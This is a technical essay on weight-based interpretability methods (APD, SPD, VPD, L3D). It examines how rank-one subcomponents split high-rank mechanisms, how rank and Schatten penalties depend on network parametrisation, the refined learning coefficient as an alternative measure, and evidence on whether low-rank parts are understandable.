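The 205 subcomponents do not reproduce the model perfectly. Using only those with importance above zero raises the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.94, the same level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

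The labels are also unreliable under adversarial testing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far an adversary could shift the model's predictions by changing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence between the original and changed predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The figure of 205 therefore depends on how hard one searches for damaging ablations, and a stricter test would probably require keeping more subcomponents.

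## What is lost when a computation needs many directions?

Rank-one parts can add up to any matrix, because a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices. SPD and VPD can therefore represent a rotation of ten dimensions as easily as a single column. But they split the rotation into ten parts even when it is a single mechanism, and someone has to notice that the parts belong together. The individual parts may not mean much either, because a different set of ten could have had the same sum.

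### Many ways to split one map

For any two perpendicular arrows $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the identity map on a plane splits into two rank-one parts:

$$I=aa^\top+bb^\top$$

The horizontal and vertical axes give one such split, the two diagonals give another, and so does every angle in between. With the axes, the two parts turn the input $(3,4)$ into $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and with the diagonals, they turn it into $(3.5,3.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$. Both pairs add up to $(3,4)$.

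The freedom in how to split a matrix into rank-one parts grows quickly with its rank. A matrix of rank $r$ can be written as $UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $A$, the product $(UA)(A^{-1}V^\top)$ is the same matrix, but it usually consists of different rank-one parts. Apart from rescalings that leave every part unchanged, the choice of $A$ has $r(r-1)$ free parameters, which is 2 at rank 2, 90 at rank 10 and 2,450 at rank 50.

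If the network needs the whole matrix on every input, SPD's objective doesn't determine these numbers. However SPD splits the matrix, every part has an importance near 1 and the parts add up to the correct sum. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, call the individual values "meaningless" in this case, because only their sum matters. They see no reason to expect two runs with different random starting points to produce the same values.

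Adding more parts doesn't help. The three arrows at 120°, $a_1,a_2,a_3$, also gave three matrices that add up to the identity. If the input is $a_1$, the first matrix returns only $\tfrac23a_1$. The other two return $-\tfrac13a_2$ and $-\tfrac13a_3$, which add up to the missing $\tfrac13a_1$ because the three arrows sum to zero. So the network needs all three parts even when the input points along one of the arrows.

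If each part were 1.5 times as large, it would return its own input in full, but the parts would then sum to 1.5 times the identity. No other choice of three parts avoids this problem, because the diagonal entries of their sum would add up to 3 instead of 2. The 50-dimensional identity couldn't be split into 100 such parts for the same reason.

This supports the prediction of Braun and colleagues that a linear map should come out as a single component. The limit doesn't apply to a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a layer using many sparsely active units. Parts that must sum to the original weights can't keep dividing the plane into narrower ranges of directions, but a transcoder can, with a unit for each range. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes how this feature splitting makes units more and more specialised as their number grows, even if the layer is just a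 linear map.

SPD can find the right number of directions for a map that needs many, but it can't return them as one component because each of its parts has rank one.

### An identity matrix inside a network

The superposition networks with an inserted identity matrix, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced, test this:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x+b)$$

The expected answer is one subcomponent of $W$ per feature, plus two subcomponents of the inserted matrix $I$ in the small network and ten in the large one.

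SPD found these numbers in both networks. In the small one, it used five of the 20 subcomponents available for $W$, and it used two for $I$ that added up to the identity. The others shrank to a negligible size. The subcomponents of $W$ matched the original columns about as well as they had without the extra matrix, with an average cosine of 1.000 and average length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031 in the two networks.

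This improves on APD, but SPD did not group the two parts of the identity. The paper leaves the grouping step implicit because the correct groups are obvious in its toy networks. They are obvious because the identity matrix was put there deliberately, and nobody has that kind of prior knowledge about a language model.

The supposed rank-50 output mechanism in the 100-function network is a less clear case. The importances of the 50 output subcomponents look noisy when plotted against the input features, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains that the subcomponents need not line up with any particular set of directions. In the two-layer version, the mechanism supposedly spans the output matrices of both layers. This interpretation is plausible, but it can't be checked against a known answer because nobody built a rank-50 mechanism into the network.

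### Features that need a plane

Language models also have features that one direction can't represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle for arithmetic with days. A circle spans two dimensions, so a linear mechanism that passes the day along has to carry two directions.

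Suppose that the seven days are equally spaced around the circle, with Monday at 0°. Moving two days ahead is then a rotation by about 103°, which has rank 2 and two equal singular values. One way to split it uses a part that reads Monday's direction and another that reads the direction perpendicular to it:

| Day | Reading along Monday's direction | Perpendicular reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
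| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The part that reads Monday's direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The perpendicular part can, but it has no natural meaning by itself, and rotating the two reading directions would give another pair that works equally well. Someone who looked at the texts where each part matters would find weekdays for both and might not realise that the parts form a circle. Real models may do this arithmetic in several nonlinear steps, so this example only illustrates what happens when a linear map acts on a circle.

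A mechanism can use a two-dimensional feature without being two-dimensional itself. For example, a mechanism that only makes the word "Monday" more likely can read a single direction. We should expect high rank mainly where a network copies or transforms the whole circle.

More recent papers present such features as a reason to decompose weights instead of activations. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, say that activation-based methods have trouble reconstructing curved families of features, among other things. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can identify known multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. The identity matrix case supports this, provided that finding the correct parts without grouping them counts as identifying the mechanism.

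### Putting the parts back together

VPD includes an explicit method for grouping subcomponents. Each subcomponent starts in its own group, and a group counts as important wherever any member has importance above 0.01. The method searches for a grouping with a low total description length, using essentially APD's formula with groups in place of components.

At each step, the algorithm ranks all possible mergers by how much they would reduce the total. It picks one at random, with probabilities that fall by about 18% for each place down the ranking, because always taking the best merger could lead to a dead end. The algorithm continues until only one group is left, then returns to the grouping it had when further mergers stopped reducing the total.

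This should work well for the identity map. Its two parts are important on the same inputs, so merging them saves an index on each of those inputs. Merging also removes the arbitrariness in SPD's directions, because the merged component is the same whichever directions SPD finds.

The weekday parts overlap slightly less, because one is important on all seven days, while the perpendicular part reads zero on Monday and is important only on the other six. With 1,024 components and each day equally frequent, merging still shortens the description if $\alpha$ is below 60.

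Mechanisms that connect different positions in a text are harder to group because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, their algorithm compares importances only at the same position. They give the example of an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. Its query subcomponent may be important at the current word and its key subcomponent only at an earlier position. If the two are never important at the same position, merging them only makes the description longer, even though each is useless without the other.

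The algorithm could also make the opposite mistake, because two unrelated subcomponents will overlap at most positions if each is important almost everywhere. The query and key subcomponents that are important almost everywhere, for example, must overlap at 96.5% of positions or more, whether or not they work together. Other evidence suggests that these two do. Their interaction is strongest over short distances, and of all the query subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues ablated in that layer, this was the only one whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent words.

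Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they used clusters "only rarely" because most subcomponents seemed interpretable without them. This is reasonable for tracing individual behaviors, but it leaves open how many of the language model's mechanisms need several directions.

When researchers decomposed the same language model from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions, according to figures Vigouroux and Sharkey take from the VPD paper. The similarity might be this low because many subcomponents belong to high-rank mechanisms that each run split differently. But incomplete training could also explain it, as could subcomponents that drift away from the directions the network uses. Comparing the sums of whole groups across runs would help, since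 a mechanism's sum doesn't depend on how a run splits it.

Another drawback of grouping after training is that the ablation test can count parts as important when the whole mechanism is not. Suppose one part of a mechanism raises an output by 5 on some input and another part lowers it by 5. Ablating the whole mechanism, fully or partially, shrinks both effects equally, so the output stays the same and the mechanism is unimportant on this input. But if the parts are separate, VPD's adversary can delete one and keep the other. This changes the output by 5, so both parts have to count as important.

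More generally, the adversary chooses one number for a component of rank ten, but ten numbers for ten separate subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary, but they don't know whether it matters much in practice. If it does, the average of 205 important subcomponents per position comes partly from splitting mechanisms that should have stayed whole. They suggest that later methods could group subcomponents during training, so that the masks treat each group as a unit.

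### Parts of higher rank from the start

Another option is to allow parts of higher rank without storing them as full matrices. Chrisman and colleagues do this in L3D, a method that decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, L3D measures how far the network's output is from its output on another, randomly chosen input, and computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. It then searches for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct the gradient for any one input.

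L3D stores subnetworks using a Tucker decomposition, which for a single weight matrix amounts to

$$M=A\,G\,B^\top$$

If $G$ is a $5\times5$ matrix, $A$ and $B$ have five columns each, and $M$ has rank at most 5. A $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ part then needs 10,025 numbers instead of a million, and all its directions stay in the same part throughout training.

Chrisman and colleagues tested this on a toy network with 30 inputs in six groups of five. The inputs in a group were always on or off together, so each group should have had one circuit of rank 5. They gave L3D eight subnetworks of rank 3. It learned one subnetwork for each group and left the other two unused. But subnetworks of rank 1 reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5.

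The data may explain why rank-one parts seem to lose little in this result. The active inputs had strengths between 0 and 1, so all five inputs in a group had the same sign. If the strengths are independent and uniformly distributed, 80% of their average squared length lies along the one direction in which all five are equal. A rank-one part could therefore perform most of the computation. If the strengths ranged from −1 to 1 instead, each of the five directions would carry 20%, and the test would be much harder for rank-one parts.

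They also applied L3D to one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, using 100 subnetworks with a rank of up to 25 in each weight matrix. The reconstruction error was 40%. They consider this relatively high and think the small number of subnetworks might be the cause. Most subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing common phrases. They didn't compare lower ranks on this model, so it's unclear whether the extra directions helped.

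L3D can keep a high-rank mechanism in a single subnetwork, but the maximum rank has to be chosen beforehand, and Chrisman and colleagues say they chose it somewhat arbitrarily. A limit that is too low could exclude part of a mechanism, while a high one allows several unrelated circuits in one subnetwork. The subnetworks also don't have to add up to the original weights, so L3D lacks the faithfulness requirement that rules out endless splitting in SPD.

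### How much is in the remainder?

The remainder is the only piece of a VPD decomposition without a limit on its rank. If the rank-one subcomponents failed to capture some high-rank computation, its weights would end up in the remainder. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues set the remainder's importance to zero on every input, so the masks can always remove it, and penalize its size.

They measured how well the language model predicts text without the remainder, using several ways of masking the subcomponents. The last column of the table gives the share of total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

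| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, including the remainder | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

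Removing the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01. This small increase accounts for the drop to 82% because a model improves very slowly towards the end of training, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. Masking the subcomponents then adds another 0.12 to 0.30, so almost all of the increase in loss comes from masking, and very little from computations that the rank-one parts failed to capture.

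High-rank computations could still cause some of the masking damage. A mechanism might use a hundred directions that each matter very little, and the importance penalty would then remove them one by one even though they matter together. The random masks leave subcomponents labelled unimportant at half strength on average, and they do about half as much damage as removing them completely (0.12 against 0.22). This is compatible with many small contributions, but also with a few important subcomponents that VPD has mislabelled.

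The adversarial results don't settle the question. The divergence from the original predictions keeps growing as the adversarial search gets longer, reaching 40.2 after 320 steps. VPD's adversary can set the strengths of both the remainder and the unimportant subcomponents, and the divergence figures don't separate their effects. Some of the damage could also come from the extra freedom the adversary gains when a high-rank mechanism is split into several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

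### Leaving most of the network whole

Vigouroux and Sharkey use the remainder for a different purpose. In targeted parameter decomposition, they look only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of target inputs and leave everything else in a full-rank remainder. On target inputs, an adversary can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On other text, the remainder always stays on. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text but not to the remainder, so mechanisms that the target inputs never use end up there.

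They used it to extract the parts of the four-layer language model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model made only of these subcomponents diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried.

The method may return only part of a high-rank mechanism if the target inputs don't use all of it. When Vigouroux and Sharkey chose a single feature as the target on the small superposition network with an identity matrix, the method returned a rank-one part of the identity, which maps that feature's direction to itself. With three features as the target, it recovered the full rank-2 matrix.

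The same effect can occur in a language model. The targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", but the same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that parts that always act together in fixed proportions on the target inputs can merge into a single rank-one part.

With so few inputs, rank hardly limits what the subcomponents can do. The two prompts have three tokens each and both begin with "import", so each weight matrix receives only five different activation vectors. Five rank-one matrices can reproduce what a matrix of any rank does to five vectors, so 120 subcomponents would suffice for all 24 matrices. A small number of rank-one subcomponents here is therefore not evidence that the underlying mechanisms have low rank.

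The parts can still be useful. In a larger model with 12 layers, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted subcomponents specific to one prompt, which removed the correct completion ("np" or "pd") and left the model's behavior on other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the writing directions of two subcomponents that belonged to different prompts. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". These results are decent evidence that the parts describe connections the network uses, at least on these prompts. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap on only two pairs of subcomponents, and they describe the task as relatively easy because the completions are short, memorised sequences.

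The remainder can also hide mechanisms that do matter for the target inputs. If a network has two mechanisms that can each produce the right output, the importance penalty favors keeping only one and leaving the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and their method missed many of the attention subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-layer model. Anyone who wants to erase a fact from a model would need to find every copy of it, including any left in the remainder.

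## Does rank measure the computation or the way the network is written?

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output on every input. A score that measures the simplicity of the computation should be the same for both. Rank meets this requirement for some ways of changing the weights but not for others, and the Schatten penalty meets it for fewer.

### Rescaling between layers

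Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So if we multiply a layer's input weights and biases by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. The ranks don't change either. But suppose the input and output matrices each had a single non-zero singular value of 1. These are now 10 and 0.1, and the penalty at $p=0.9$ has gone from 2 to

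$$10^{0.9}+0.1^{0.9}\approx 8.1$$

Here the Schatten penalty's scale dependence also distorts the comparison between layers. A direction in the input matrix now adds far more to the penalty than one in the output matrix, so the penalty pushes training strongly toward lowering the rank of the input matrix and hardly at all toward lowering the rank of the output matrix.

One remedy that takes little compute is to balance the network before decomposing it, by scaling each neuron so that its input and output weights have equal length. For a pair of singular values $a$ and $b$, the lowest penalty possible under rescaling is $2(ab)^{p/2}$, reached when the two are made equal. Ordinary weight decay also favors balanced weights, so trained networks may already be fairly balanced, but APD's hand-written network was not subject to weight decay.

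The ReLU trick isn't exact for GELU, the smoother function in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But attention heads can be rewritten in even more ways. A head's value matrix extracts information from a position and its output matrix writes the result, with only linear steps in between. So multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by that matrix's inverse, doesn't change what the head does. The ranks stay the same, but the singular values can change a lot.

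SPD and VPD mostly avoid this problem because the importance of a subcomponent doesn't depend on its size, though VPD's penalty on the remainder still depends on size.

### One layer or two

Rank can give different values for the same computation when it is spread over a different number of layers. For example, suppose ten neurons all read a number $x$, each with its own threshold, and add their results to one output. If they share a layer, their input weights and output weights each form a rank-one matrix, for a total rank of 2. If five of them are moved to the next layer, with a residual connection that carries $x$ past the first, the function is unchanged, but there are four rank-one matrices, for a total rank of 4. With $\alpha=8$ and 1,024 components, the description-length formula gives 26 bits per use for the one-layer version and 42 for the two-layer version.

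The Schatten penalty increases less than rank does. At $p=0.9$, with all weights equal to 1, it rises from 5.6 to 8.3, or by 46%. A neuron adds more to the penalty when it is alone in its layer. At $p=1$, adding a tenth neuron to a layer where the component already has nine raises the penalty by about 0.32, but adding it to an otherwise empty layer raises the penalty by 2.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD still slightly privileges layers, because the rank of a weight matrix is defined only with reference to a layer. They would prefer a method that is unaffected by any rewriting of the network that preserves its algorithm. They expect APD to find components that span many layers, but with more difficulty than components that span few.

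This was one of their two suggested explanations for the misplaced output weights in the gated-function network. All four functions write to the same output, so a component that already has output weights in a layer can take on another function's weights there without increasing its rank. That fits the first explanation, but the run can't rule out the other, that hand-written weights are harder to decompose.

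Some computations need two layers because the second step uses the result of the first. Adding up ranks doesn't distinguish these from a single step stored in two places.

Replacing the penalty with rank-one parts doesn't solve this. The identity matrix inserted into the superposition networks changes none of their outputs, but SPD needs extra subcomponents for it on almost every input, so the network counts as more complex.

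### Directions the data never use

Rank also depends only on the weights. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a rank of 1,000, but its input activations always lie in the same 20 dimensions. Then at most 20 of the directions included in its rank affect the network's behavior.

The decomposition methods can handle this extreme case. Keeping an unused direction in an active component raises the penalty without improving the output, so APD can move that direction to a component that is never active, where the simplicity term does not penalize it. Braun and colleagues therefore expect components to leave out directions that have no activations along them or no effect downstream.

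Directions that the network uses only weakly are more awkward. An identity map on two dimensions has rank 2 and a Schatten penalty of 2, even if the activations are a hundred times larger along one axis than along the other. A natural correction is to weight the matrix by the activations. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $aa^\top$ over the activation vectors $a$ that enter a matrix $M$, and compute the penalty from the singular values of

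$$M\,\Sigma^{1/2}$$

where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma$, with no negative eigenvalues. The squares of these singular values add up to the average squared length of the output $Ma$, so they measure how strongly the matrix acts on the activations it really receives. If the typical activations in the example have sizes 1 and 0.01 along the two axes, the weighted singular values are 1 and 0.01, and the penalty at $p=0.9$ falls from 2 to about 1.02. Strictly speaking, the weighted rank is still 2, so one needs a penalty or a cutoff to benefit from the weighting.

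For a rank-one part $uv^\top$, the weighted singular value is the length of $u$ times the typical size of $v\cdot a$. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same product, computed separately for each input, as one of their two measures of how active a subcomponent is. They point out that a subcomponent can interact strongly with the activations and still not matter if later parts of the network suppress its effect.

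Weighting by activations alone also doesn't fix the rescaling problem. After the rescaling, the output matrix is ten times smaller but receives activations ten times larger, so its weighted strength returns to 1, while the input matrix still has a strength of 10. To correct the input matrix too, one can also weight each output direction by how strongly the network's final output responds to it, estimated from gradients. The table shows the calculation for a single ReLU neuron with an input of 1 and weights of 1 before rescaling.

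| Score for the two matrices | Original weights | After rescaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total rank | 2 | 2 |
| Schatten penalty, $p=0.9$ | 2 | 8.1 |
| The same, weighted by activations | 2 | 8.9 |
| The same, weighted by activations and gradients | 2 | 2 |

The gradients rely on the same linear approximation that made APD's attributions unreliable, so the weights that control a sharply focused attention head would look simple no matter how complicated they were.

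The weighted singular values also depend on the choice of data. If the network needs a mechanism on only 1% of inputs, and the other inputs produce no activation along its directions, averaging over all inputs reduces its weighted singular values tenfold. The mechanism would then seem simple just because it is rare. Averaging only over the inputs where a component is active avoids this, but it causes another problem for narrow components. With a single input vector, the weighted matrix can't have a rank above 1, whatever the original matrix was. The same limit made low rank uninformative for the two "import" prompts.

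Even with both kinds of weighting, the score is still a sum over layers. An inserted identity matrix would still count.

### Measuring how precisely the weights must be set

Braun and colleagues wanted a quantity that doesn't depend on layers, and speculated that some variation of the weight-refined local learning coefficient might work. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced this coefficient to study how the parts of a network develop during training. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same behavior.

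To compute it, choose some of the network's weights and hold the rest fixed. Let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the chosen weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance does:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

If the loss rises as $v^2$ when a single weight moves a distance $v$, the allowed interval has length $2\sqrt t$. Halving $t$ divides this length by $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If the loss rises as $v^4$, $\lambda=\tfrac14$, and a weight with no effect contributes zero. With $d$ independent quadratic directions, $\lambda=d/2$. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weight directions that affect the loss, except that directions along which the loss is very flat at first count for less.

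Wang and colleagues interpret the learning coefficient $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the remaining error halves. This connects it to the motivation for VPD's frequency penalty, which rests on the assumption that an error in a subcomponent's weights does damage proportional to the $n$-th power of the error. A single direction with that property has $\lambda=1/n$. In VPD's argument, $n$ is the same for every subcomponent, whereas the learning coefficient would measure it.

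The definition fixes all three problems, at least in theory. Multiplying the chosen weights by 10 multiplies both volumes by the same constant, which cancels. Moving five of the ten neurons to another layer makes no difference if one varies the same twenty weights, because the loss still depends on them in the same way. Directions that the data never use contribute nothing.

Redundant steps needn't add to $\lambda$ either. If an output depends only on the product of two non-zero weights, varying both gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$, because a change in one weight can be offset by a change in the other, leaving the loss unchanged. Adding a third factor still gives $\tfrac12$. This holds only if the weights are varied together. Measuring $\lambda$ for each weight separately and adding the results gives 1 for two factors and 1.5 for three.

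### What the coefficient found in attention heads

Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for each of the 16 attention heads in a small two-layer language model, throughout its training. Heads that did similar jobs had similar curves. At the end of training, the second-layer heads with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets or repeating what came after an earlier occurrence of the same word. Heads with higher values tended to have memorised a larger number of common phrases.

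A simplicity measure ought to distinguish a head that applies one general rule from one that stores a long list of phrases. But the heads' matrices all have the same shape, and the two kinds of head may well have the same rank.

The measure also depended on the choice of data. Two heads that both continued repeated patterns had nearly identical values on the training data, but on computer code one had a much higher value than the other. This let Wang and colleagues predict a difference between the heads. They confirmed it by showing that removing the head with the higher value did more damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

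I think this is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one small architecture. Wang and colleagues estimated the number of memorised phrases from the thousand positions where removing each head hurt predictions most. They couldn't sort the heads confidently using only the values at the end of training, and needed to see how those values changed during training. Someone decomposing a finished network may have only its final weights.

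### Why it is hard to use as a penalty

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Wang and colleagues instead move the chosen weights around their trained values with noisy gradient steps, add a term that pulls them back, and measure how much the loss rises on average. For transformers, they say there is reason to trust the order of the resulting numbers, but they don't claim the numbers are accurate. The estimate is also less independent of scale than the theory, because the pull and the step size depend on distances between weights.

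One of their concerns is that the method assumes the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify. This would be easier to deal with in parameter decomposition, where the loss can be the difference from the original network's output. The original weights are then at a minimum because the difference there is zero.

It is less clear which weights to vary for a parameter component. An attention head is a definite set of weights, but a parameter component is a vector that may have non-zero entries for every weight in the network. Varying all the weights where it is non-zero could therefore mean varying the whole network, which would give every component the same score. Varying only the component's overall strength gives a $\lambda$ of at most $\tfrac12$, however complicated the component is. A more sensible choice is to vary the vectors $u$ and $v$ that make up the component.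 For a rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that leaves 1,999 independent numbers, so $\lambda$ is about 1,000 if the loss rises quadratically in all 1,999 directions.

This would measure the precision needed in the weights, which differs from the number of attributions that APD's formula counts. It also wouldn't give simple patterns a lower value. An identity map on 64 dimensions has 4,096 weights. If the activations use every dimension and every output matters, changing any weight changes the behavior, so the map's coefficient is 2,048, the same as for an arbitrary rotation.

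Estimating the coefficient for thousands of subcomponents at every training step would also take a great deal of compute, so it seems more practical as a check on a finished decomposition. A related measure that takes less compute is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This rank counts the directions along which the loss curves. But Wang and colleagues found it hard to estimate reliably, and it did not clearly reflect the structure that the learning coefficient had revealed.

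### Which description should be short?

Bushnaq and colleagues trace the difficulty to what interpretability methods describe. Methods that decompose activations are used to find a short list of active directions and their strengths. VPD is used to find a short description of the parameters that matter on an input, consisting of the important subcomponents and their indices. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the forward pass, meaning the nonlinear transformations that turn an input into an output. They call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy" for the length of that description, and they have no reason to think that rank-one parts and the frequency penalty are the best proxies available.

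The ten neurons show how much these descriptions can differ. They can produce a curve with ten bends, while a thousand such neurons can produce one with a thousand bends. In both cases the input and output matrices have rank one, so APD's formula gives 26 bits per use for either curve. The formula doesn't count the thresholds or what happens at the neurons. The learning coefficient would probably be much higher for the thousand neurons, since many more weights would need precise values.

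VPD doesn't describe this step either. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but they acknowledge that the resulting graph isn't enough to compute the model's output. A full explanation would be an algorithm that could run in place of the network, and writing one requires knowing how subcomponents combine when they feed the same neurons.

Their first look suggests that these combinations may be simpler than the worst case. They speculate that this is due to the ablation test, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact. VPD would then favor simpler computations for a reason unrelated to rank, though they describe the evidence as far from definitive.

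## Are low-rank parts easier for people to understand?

Researchers limit the rank of components mostly because they want parts that people can understand. Goodfire gives this reason for building VPD from rank-one matrices, saying that each piece should be simple enough to understand both alone and together with the others. This assumes that low-rank parts are understandable. APD's rank penalty also relies on the converse, an independent claim that understandable parts have low rank. If that claim were false, the penalty would push training away from some of the parts people are looking for.

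### A shift and a random matrix

Both claims have simple counterexamples. Suppose a layer holds 100 numbers in a row, and a matrix moves each number one place to the right, except the last, which it moves to the front. That sentence describes the matrix completely. But the matrix preserves the length of every input vector, so all 100 of its singular values are 1 and its rank is 100, the highest possible for its size.

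The outer product of two random vectors with 100 entries each has rank 1, but specifying it takes 199 independent numbers. The vectors have 200 entries in total, but doubling one vector and halving the other gives the same product, so one fewer number is needed. At 8 bits per number, that is about 1,600 bits, and no rule shortens the list because the entries are random.

The table compares these two matrices with a third that has the 100 numbers in a random order. All three have the same Frobenius norm, and the description-length column uses $\alpha=8$ and 1,024 components.

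| Matrix | Rank | Schatten penalty, $p=0.9$ | Bits per use in APD's formula | Needed to specify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one place | 100 | 100 | 810 | One sentence |
| Random reordering | 100 | 100 | 810 | About 525 bits |
| Random rank-one matrix | 1 | 7.9 | 18 | About 1,600 bits |

The shift and the random reordering have the same singular values, so any penalty computed from singular values is the same for both. Yet the shift follows a short rule, while describing the random reordering requires listing where each entry goes.

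In one sense, even a random rank-one matrix is easy to understand. Every rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction, so knowing the rank tells us the form of the explanation. We still have to find out what the two directions mean, and random directions mean nothing. The directions in a trained network aren't random, so whether people can understand them is an empirical question.

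The shift causes a different problem if only one of the 100 numbers is non-zero at a time. SPD could then split it into 100 rank-one parts, such as one that moves the third number to the fourth place. Each part is easy to label and each input needs only one, so this is a very good decomposition by SPD's standards. VPD's grouping method would also leave the parts separate, because it merges parts that are important on the same inputs, and no two of these parts are. A person reading the 100 labels would still have to notice that they all follow the same rule.

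### Copying a token

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) reports a milder version of this in a trained network. The network had two layers with one attention head each and no neurons. Its input was a sequence of random tokens with a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and it had to predict the token that followed the first marker.

The network can solve this task in two steps, which together form a small induction head. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the previous token and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

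Christensen and Smith decomposed the network with a version of SPD whose importance predictor could use information from other positions in the sequence. For five of the six query, key and value matrices, SPD used a single subcomponent each. For the value matrix in the second layer, which does the copying, it used 11, with about five active at a time.

The researchers believe the value matrix needs more than one direction because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens. A single direction could in principle carry 128 different strengths, but the network would then have to tell neighbouring strengths apart. The copying step therefore has the highest rank in the network, although it is probably the easiest to explain, since it passes on whatever token is there. Finding the right token is harder to explain, yet it needs only one direction in each matrix. This step involves matching a key at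 one position with a query at the next, and when the researchers removed the position information from that query, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

In this network, rank seems to reflect how many different things a step must be able to pass on rather than how complicated its rule is. This is only one toy network, and the number 11 probably also depends on how training happened to arrange the tokens.

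In the same experiment, Christensen and Smith compared SPD with singular value decomposition, greedily approximating the weight matrices by keeping only some of their singular directions. They report that SPD matched the original network's outputs with a smaller decomposition. Keeping a few singular directions also produces low-rank matrices, but the best directions for approximating a matrix aren't necessarily the ones the task needs.

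### Labels and intruders

The largest body of evidence on whether people can understand rank-one parts comes from VPD's four-layer language model. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each label, they gave Gemini up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent was important, with 20 tokens of context on either side, and lists of the tokens most strongly associated with the subcomponent in the input and in the four-layer model's predictions.

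Many of the labels are specific, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes", but others are not, such as "fires universally on most tokens" and "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". Bushnaq and colleagues also found mistakes. The labels for two query subcomponents omit that they react mainly to the tokens just after the start of a sequence.

A label by itself is weak evidence that a part is understandable, because the labelling model has to return one whether or not there is a pattern. Intruder detection is a better test. A language model sees four passages that activate the part and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. This should be easy if the other four have something in common. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

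VPD's results depended on what counted as active. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, its scores improved drastically, matching those of transcoders trained in the usual way and beating those of transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. The threshold seems reasonable, since it hardly changes how well the subcomponents reproduce the model.

The test has two larger limitations. The judge was a language model, so the scores don't directly measure what people understand. The test also shows only whether the passages that activate a part have something in common. A part that reacts only to the word "it" could pass even if nobody knows what the network does with that information.

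The comparison also provides little evidence about rank, because rank barely varies in it. Every VPD subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, as does every unit of an ordinary transcoder, though the transcoder unit has a nonlinear step in between. If both score well, the reason could be that each part reads only one direction, that few parts are active at once, or that training rewards parts with narrow roles.

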